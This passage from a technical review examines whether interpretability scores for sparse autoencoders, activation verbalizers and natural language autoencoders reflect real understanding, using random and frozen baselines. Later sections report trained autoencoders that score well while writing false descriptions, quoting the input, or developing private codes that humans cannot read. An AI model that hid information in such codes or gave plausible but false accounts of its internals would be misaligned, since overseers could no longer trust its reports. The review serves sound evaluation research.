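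A tighter restriction would limit how far the map can stretch an activation. This would block the stretching in the construction above, but not the version with rotations, because rotations preserve length. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a limit for a different purpose, in its definition of a representation.

Testing on held-out swaps helps only if the test inputs differ from the training inputs in the right way. New sentences with familiar names did not expose the randomized Pythia model, but new names did. Testing on new names assumes that a network encodes a variable the same way for every name, so it could wrongly reject a variable that the network stores separately for each name. It may also miss parasite features, since the maps for gender and carrying both worked on held-out data.

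Repeating the search on a randomized network gives a baseline. For the non-linear maps on the indirect-object task, this baseline is 100% when the names are familiar, so the trained network cannot beat it. The baseline also depends on the network's size. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could not raise the IIA of small random networks above chance on the equality task, but could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A fair comparison therefore needs the same architecture, the same kind of map and the same amount of training.

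A parasite feature would probably beat this baseline too, because a random network is unlikely to have a direction that adds ten to a sum. Exposing one requires searching the trained network for an algorithm it almost certainly doesn't use, such as the rule linking gender to the verb. This search would serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If it makes gender control the verb about as well as grammatical number does, its success with number is not evidence that the network follows the normal rule.

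## Sparse autoencoders: good scores from random parts and random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike causal abstraction, it doesn't require a researcher to start with an algorithm in mind. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one thing the network represents, such as legal language. Nobody has a list of the true features to check the dictionary against, so researchers score SAEs on how well they reconstruct activations and on how easily people or models can describe and use the directions. SAEs can do well on these scores even if some of their own parts are random or they are trained on a random network.

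### How an SAE works

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than an activation has numbers. Each feature $f_j$ has its own direction, and only a few are present at once:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $x$ is an activation of $n$ numbers, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. An SAE tries to learn this decomposition with an encoder and a decoder:

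$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a latent, which fires when it is above zero, and each latent has a direction, its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder therefore determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The standard training objective is to minimize

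$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big],$$

where the second term penalizes activity in the latents. Some designs control the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest for each activation, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so the number can vary from one activation to the next. Researchers write L0 for the average number of latents that fire.

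### Explained variance and loss recovered

The simplest score compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

A small error may still destroy something the network needs, so researchers also put the reconstruction into the network in place of the activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Let $L$ be the average prediction loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula:

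$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The score therefore depends heavily on how much zeroing the activation hurts the network. Suppose the network's loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.5 with the SAE's reconstruction, which cuts the probability it gives the right token by about 40% on a typical prediction. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 13, the SAE scores 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%. If the baseline instead replaces the activation with its average, which raises the loss to only 5, the same SAE scores 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%.

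*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objects to scoring SAEs against zeros because zeroing the running sum that passes between layers is so destructive that even a poor account of the network's behaviour can score high. The paper's own SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on this measure. The paper suggests measuring how much computing power it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model that uses the reconstruction. Zeros are still common, and both *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use them in their formulas. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that scores based on zeros are not comparable with scores based on averages.

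### Copying the activation

Both scores reach their maximum if the SAE simply copies its input, which takes no training if enough latents can fire. Any number equals its positive part minus its negative part:

$$x_i = \max(x_i, 0) - \max(-x_i, 0)$$

An SAE with two latents for each of the $n$ numbers can store these parts separately and subtract one from the other. At most one latent in each pair fires, so L0 is at most $n$. The reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary is just the list of the activation's original coordinates. (An autoencoder that passes the activation through a written description can copy too, by repeating the input text.)

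A low L0 rules out this solution. Each activation in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, has 2,304 numbers, and researchers typically allow its SAEs a few hundred active latents at most. But loss recovered changes little with L0. In one set of SAEs from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it fell only from 0.997 to 0.979 as L0 dropped from 1,924 to 107, while a score for how well a model could describe the latents rose from 0.689 to 0.844. A figure such as "99% of loss recovered" therefore means little without the L0.

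### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Even at the right L0, an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed this with artificial data whose true features were known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

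When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can explain much of the variance while learning only the most common features, partly because the most common 8% account for slightly more than half of all occurrences in the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used.

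The result for equally common features needs a different explanation, which a rough calculation suggests. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector usually has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times would remove around 90%, even if the vector had nothing to do with the dictionary. A large dictionary can therefore reconstruct vectors well without containing the correct features, although an SAE won't do quite as well as this calculation because it has to choose its latents all at once.

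These figures aren't reliable estimates for real networks, because the artificial features occurred independently, whereas real ones are correlated. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues found the same ranking with less extreme numbers. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained almost the same share of variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.644 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK.

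### Freezing parts of the SAE

Without true features to check against, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real activations by preventing parts of them from learning. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when latents fire are random and stay fixed, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.
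- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on explained variance and three other scores. For the label score, a language model reads up to 15 passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short label, such as "math expressions". Another copy of the model then gets only the label and 100 new passages, half of which make the latent fire, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second copy's accuracy, and random guessing would score about 50%.

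Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a person's profession or a programming language. The researcher picks the latent whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a probe on that latent alone. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher encodes "Paris", replaces some of its latents with those for "Tokyo" and puts the result back into the network. The network should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

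The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Label score | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.87 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.641 |

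The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the label and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. Neither baseline came close to the trained SAEs on all three measures, since the soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 worse at probing and the frozen decoder was 0.17 worse at editing.

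"Match" also overstates how well the frozen variants did across the whole study. Korznikov and colleagues compared five frozen variants with trained SAEs for two designs and three network layers, 30 comparisons in all. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated on the same SAE. On one-latent probing, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.692 and 0.721 is smaller, so it may be noise, but the same noise could hide a real advantage.

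A trivial strategy for the editing score is to make an edit that does nothing, which should score about 0.5 because it never changes the target fact and always preserves the others. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527. We can therefore learn little about either trained or frozen SAEs from their close scores on that layer, or on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where trained SAEs scored about 0.51. Only the results from layer 12 are informative, because the trained SAE there scored well above 0.5, while the frozen decoder's 0.554 is not much better than doing nothing.

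### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The most impressive figures for the baselines come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much that decoder can learn. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Let $r$ be the random starting direction. At the limit, the final direction is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$, and the squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1. Training can choose $u$ freely, so 36% of the squared length of $d$ can be learned.

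Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint prevents the SAE from finding the network's features. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 latents could turn far enough to point exactly along a given feature. That may be right, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, while a soft-frozen latent can point $u$ at the feature and reach a cosine of about 0.6, roughly 29 times as much.

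Their own results suggest that this freedom matters. They repeated the experiment with tighter limits on how far the direction can move. The ordinary frozen decoder is the extreme case, in which it can't move at all. All the SAEs in this table start from directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest component free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
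|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that the probing and editing scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95, and conclude that these scores are insensitive to what the SAE has learned. But removing the remaining learned component, of size 0.31, lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12, which brings the editing score most of the way down to that of an edit that does nothing. This small component evidently accounts for much of both scores, so the soft-frozen decoder is a restricted SAE and not a control without learning.

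(The frozen decoder in the earlier table did better, with an explained variance of 0.570, because its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. It therefore had some information about the trained network from the start.)

Sparse probing doesn't fall in the last row because the probe doesn't use the decoder, only the latents computed by a freely trained encoder. The label score doesn't use the decoder either, because it depends only on when a latent fires. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.87 therefore comes from comparing one trained encoder with another. The frozen encoder is the appropriate baseline for both scores, and it did noticeably worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.138 above chance, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE, and only about 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7.

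Still, 0.138 above chance is a lot for latents that fire according to random weights. One reason is that their inputs are activations from a trained network, which contain plenty of information about professions and programming languages. Another, which Korznikov and colleagues mention, is that the researcher picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and with so many, some will line up with it by chance.

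Korznikov and colleagues' argument holds up only in a narrower form than their abstract suggests. A dictionary whose directions remain largely random can support labels and edits about as well as a fully trained one, so those scores can't show that an SAE's directions are the network's own features. They describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Chanin's results with artificial data also show that sparse probing has some value. Across 35 trained SAEs and a few controls, accuracy with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin advises against using two other SAEBench tests at all. With 500 latents deleted, their scores fell as training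 went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

### SAEs on randomized networks

All these experiments used activations from trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized the rest. A third version was the original model before any training.

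Their control instead kept the trained weights and gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

To score each label, a language model used it to judge whether marks on tokens in a passage were in the right places. The test covered 100 latents per SAE, and the results were reported as AUROC. The curves for trained and randomized networks were close together, and both were far from the control, which stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores such as explained variance broadly followed the same pattern.

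Heap and colleagues also published randomly chosen example latents with their scores. The table shows the average scores for the Pythia-6.9B examples, with two latents from each of layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. It also shows the paper's measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to, which is explained below.

| Network | Label score (AUROC) | Token entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Token entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
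|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Random, with trained token vectors | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Ten latents per row are too few to tell whether the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 is real, but they show how high a random network can score.

Comparison with the control suggests that random networks score well because they give the same token a similar activation each time, much as random encoders let probes identify the input word. An SAE can then assign a latent to that token, and a labelling model can easily describe the latent. In the control, the weights are trained but tokens no longer have consistent vectors, so there is nothing simple to describe. The label score therefore seems to depend more on whether tokens are recognizable than on whether the network has learned anything.

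Heap and colleagues give a more general version of this explanation. If an activation is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sparse sum of the same features with new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on structure already in the text. They also found signs that random layers make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

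The similarity has exceptions. Loss recovered is not meaningful for a randomized network, because the network predicts very poorly with or without the SAE. The re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more than the models from before training did, possibly because the latter's initial weights had a different scale. Label scores in the trained Pythia-6.9B also fell in later layers, where one would expect the most abstract features. The six example latents from layers 20, 24 and 28 average only 0.75.

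Label scores can also fail to reveal a poor SAE. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a tiny SAE with only four active latents. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than those of the full-sized SAEs, but its label scores were similar.

### A measure of abstractness

To detect what the label score missed, Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$, across the passages where it fires most strongly. The entropy is

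$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and grows as the activity spreads. In the trained network, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized networks it stayed low. One latent in layer 16 of a randomized Pythia-6.9B fired almost only on the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and a label score of 0.969.

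Entropy alone can't measure abstractness, since the control's latents have the highest entropy but respond to nothing in particular. It is more useful when combined with label scores. In randomized networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower label scores. Only the trained network had latents with high values of both, such as one in layer 20 that fired on parts of surnames (entropy 0.639, label score 0.900). These results suggest that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from randomized ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise, though they call the entropy measure preliminary.

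Some of the example labels scored highly even though they were wrong, which raises a more basic doubt about the score. In layer 12 of a randomized network, one latent fired most strongly on words such as "undaunted", "headhunted" and "haunted". Its label described the token "ol" appearing in various words, often as a suffix, but scored 0.926. Another latent fired on "times", as in "Assam Times" and "story times". Its label was about "rise" and "lock", but scored 0.910. The scoring model may have used something else about the marked tokens, such as the fact that the same one recurred.

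### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can also be only partly right, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which metrics detect this. In its example, a neuron fires on pets, and the test set consists of images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the neuron's activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

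| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall, and "cat" has perfect precision. A common test, in which people judge whether a label fits the inputs that activate a neuron most, measures only recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with the correct label for a neuron, represented as a list of the inputs it applies to. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the label too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the scores of selected metrics dropped by more than 0.001, across neurons from vision and language models.

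| Metric | Lower score when too narrow | Lower score when too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

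Only five of the 18 metrics tested passed: F1, IoU, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), correlation and cosine similarity. The random additions and deletions are artificial, but results were essentially the same with real broader categories. The label scores for SAEs use metrics that failed. Korznikov and colleagues measured accuracy on a half-and-half test set, which is a balanced accuracy, and Heap and colleagues used AUROC. Both metrics are weak at detecting labels that are too broad.

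The problem is worst for rare features, which SAEs are built to have. Suppose a latent fires only on "Friday", but its label is "days of the week". "Friday" occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and other days occur in another 6,000. In a test with 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, the label fits all of the first 50 and only about three of the others, so its accuracy is about 97%. Over the whole collection, the label fits 7,000 passages, but the latent fires on only 1,000 of them, so the label's precision is 14% and its F1 score is 0.25.

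A label can also score well by being too narrow, such as when it names only one token. If a latent fires strongly on "funeral" and weakly on many other words about death, the label "the word funeral" will fit nearly all of the strongest passages. A test that draws mostly on those passages will mostly miss the other words. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) picks its active examples with a probability proportional to how strongly the neuron fires. It reports a label score of 0.866 for a sparse network and 0.565 for an ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. These comparisons don't show what a sparse network with random weights would score.

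*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its tests using only randomly chosen passages. The scores were significantly lower, but the SAE's latents still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the choice of passages doesn't account for all of the SAE's success.

Better metrics would fix the scores for "days of the week" and "the word funeral", but not the score for the latent that fires on "record" in a randomized network. The label "the word record" is neither too broad nor too narrow for that latent, so it would also do well on F1 and correlation. Anyone could write a matching detector that just searches the text for the word.

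## Text descriptions of activations: repeating the input

A verbalizer is a language model that receives one activation from another model, the target, and writes text about it. The text only has to describe that activation, whereas a label for an SAE latent has to fit every passage on which the latent fires. Some verbalizers answer a question about the activation, and researchers score them on whether the answers are correct. Others, called natural language autoencoders, write a free description, and researchers score them on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

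A verbalizer can score well on both metrics by repeating the target's input, much as models that explain their own answers can pass the Counterfactual Test by copying. An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, and that text is often enough to answer the question or rebuild the activation. But repeating the text tells people nothing new, because anyone who can extract the activation already has it.

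### Answering without the activations

Patchscopes is the simpler of two common question-answering methods, and it needs no training if the verbalizer and the target are copies of the same model. The researcher gives the verbalizer an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of its activations with one from the target, and lets it continue. The other method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), inserts the target's activations for every token at one layer and fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about them. Anthropic later published activation oracles, which extend this approach to arbitrary questions.

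*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a benchmark from earlier verbalizer research. The target reads a text about, say, the United States, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency. In other questions, it must name an athlete's sport or a product's maker. The input-only baseline gives the same language model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions.

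| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst despite generous scoring. Researchers insert the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and give credit if any output contains the correct answer. LIT tied with the baseline overall on Llama, but it was significantly better on the two sets about athletes (for example, 0.84 against 0.76 for naming the sport) and significantly worse on matching foods with countries.

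A tie doesn't prove that LIT ignores what the target has learned. The verbalizer and the target started as the same model, so both contain the same information about currencies. The benchmark can't distinguish a verbalizer that reports the target's information from one that identifies the country and supplies the currency from its own weights, because the two would score about the same.

To test whether the second route was available, Li and colleagues trained an inversion model to recover the input text from the target's activations at layer 15. They then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama, without any activations. When the inversion model had the activations of all tokens, this procedure averaged 0.64, the same as with the original text. With only one activation, the recovered text was much less accurate, and the best version averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.10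 when it was also limited to one source layer and one output. The activations therefore contain enough of the input to account for the benchmark scores, although this doesn't show that verbalizers work this way.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

A better test gives the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes matched stereotypes associated with the names. LIT named the right country for 72% of people, but a model that had never seen the biographies was right 36% of the time from the names alone, so some of LIT's correct answers may have come from the names rather than from the target's knowledge.

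They then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Given activations from this target, the verbalizers produced answers that matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

In the last version, both the names and the attributes were invented words. The table shows how accuracy, averaged over the six attributes, depended on which model had trained on the invented facts.

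| Trained on the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The zeros are weaker evidence against the verbalizers than they appear, since a verbalizer is unlikely to produce a word it has never seen. A linear probe trained on the activations also averaged just 0.25, so the activations may have held the facts only weakly. The strongest evidence against the verbalizers is in the last row, where they did as well with a target that had never encountered the facts as with one that had learned them. Their correct answers for the target that hadn't seen the facts can't have come from its knowledge, though some may have been lucky guesses, since the dataset for retraining the verbalizer had at most ten possible values per attribute.

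These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and questions with short factual answers. A verbalizer might still accurately report information that biographies don't contain, such as the target model's plans.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Question-answering verbalizers need training examples with known answers, and for most of what a network computes, nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by testing each description on a round trip from activation to text and back. Anthropic, where they work, gives the reason in its announcement: nobody can check a description directly without knowing what the activation encodes. Training repeats four steps:

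1. Run the target on a text and take the activation $h$ at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert $h$ into a fixed prompt, in place of one token's vector. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, reads the prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, a copy of the target that ends at the layer $h$ came from. A learned linear map with an added constant turns its last activation into a guess, $\hat{h}(z)$.
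4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a low error.

The score is the explained variance of the reconstruction $\hat{h}(z)$, as for SAEs, computed after scaling all activations to length 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

This score does not require $z$ to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while explained variance rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude sees only the input text and lists what a language model reading it would probably attend to. A penalty then limits how far the verbalizer moves from this style. The autoencoder therefore starts by imitating guesses based only on the input, and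 this warm start already yields an explained variance of 0.3–0.4.

### Why the score rewards quotation

The reconstructor's design makes recent input especially valuable. Let $f$ be the target's layers up to the chosen one, so that the activation at the last of $T$ tokens is $h = f(x_1, \dots, x_T)$. Suppose the description quotes the last $k$ tokens, and the reconstructor still behaves like the layers it was copied from. The error is then

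$$\lVert f(x_1, \dots, x_T) - f(x_{T-k+1}, \dots, x_T)\rVert^2,$$

which is small whenever the earlier text has little influence on the activation. In practice the match is less exact. The reconstructor changes during training, and its last activation comes a few tokens after the description ends. But the learned map can correct for part of this difference.

Quoting the input can raise a description's score even for features the description doesn't explain. If the target detects that a sentence is sarcastic, the activation may encode the sarcasm. When the description quotes that sentence, the reconstructor can detect the sarcasm in the same way and include it in the reconstruction. This raises explained variance, but a reader still can't tell from the description whether the target detected the sarcasm.

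Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated this strategy, which they call input inversion. Their descriptions sometimes quote the context word for word, but most of their content isn't quotation. They point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer contexts they train on, and suggest that in so little space, describing the model's processing may be more useful than quoting. They add that stronger optimization could still lead to copying. However, the length limit does little to prevent copying if the last few words of the context account for most of the score.

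### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

A replication by Zhang and Turner, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, suggests that they do. Zhang and Turner trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, changing only the descriptions used for the warm start. In one run, they told Claude to make every statement in those descriptions false. In another, they kept only the final paragraph of each normal description, which is about the last token. A language model then judged the claims in the trained autoencoders' descriptions against the text. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody can check it against the network's computation.

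| Descriptions for the warm start | Explained variance after warm start | Final explained variance | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Last-token paragraph only | – | 0.67 | – |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions almost caught up with the normally trained one in explained variance, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Even with normal training, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

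Training removes some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description, it disappeared within 100 of the roughly 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same every time takes up space and doesn't help the reconstructor produce the right activation. But a false sentence can help if it varies with the input. If the verbalizer always mentions a cookbook when the text is about gardening, the reconstructor can learn to treat "cookbook" as a sign of gardening.

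Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly in its false descriptions, and the autoencoder learned to do the same. One test passage about gym training broke off mid-word, at "exer". Both autoencoders got most of the details wrong but quoted "exer". Together with the 0.67 for the last-token paragraph, this suggests that a correct ending and a rough idea of the topic are enough to get most of the score.

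A quick follow-up experiment tested quoting the input directly. A reconstructor given the exact last 64 tokens of the text reached an explained variance of 0.81, higher than any complete autoencoder in the table. The verbalizer couldn't recover those tokens from a single activation, and the full round trip scored only 0.19 before reinforcement learning and 0.67 after it. By then the verbalizer was writing loose imitations of the passage, usually with the right theme or tone and often with the right last word. These autoencoders may therefore not copy the input because they can't recover it accurately enough, rather than because the score favours better descriptions.

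Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and Zhang and Turner used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. They note that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details counted as plausible. However, its explained variance was only 0.61, so the autoencoder with less accurate descriptions reconstructed activations better.

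Lek and colleagues found the same tendency within training runs. They trained autoencoders for three open models and tracked an index of unsupported claims and writing defects, which correlated with explained variance at 0.78 to 0.96. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76–93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a sentence that gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the Qwen autoencoder produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

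From one of these same descriptions alone, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone who knows that a sentence is about to give a real name can choose the right continuation without knowing the name. But the test measures information about the input, and a model that had read the input would pass it easily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own evaluations and use them only to compare autoencoders with one another.

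### Does the reconstruction depend on the claims?

False details may have little effect on the reconstruction because the reconstructor doesn't use them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on Anthropic's released Qwen autoencoder by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound because the test isn't sensitive. When Dingeto applied a related test to a topic that the activation was known to encode, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, but it became much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, so the reconstructor does rely on words that convey the general subject.

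Changing one detail may also have little effect because the others still point to the same activation. In an informal test of Anthropic's released models, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered explained variance by 0.39, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.10. Together, the false names evidently improve the reconstruction, even if it hardly matters whether any one of them is right.

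A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together can also develop a private code, in which a false word has a meaning that only the pair shares. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on artificial texts whose true content was known. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbalizer's descriptions. For the coded words, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording but not codes that use false names, because a name would survive all three changes.

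### Evidence that the descriptions go beyond the input

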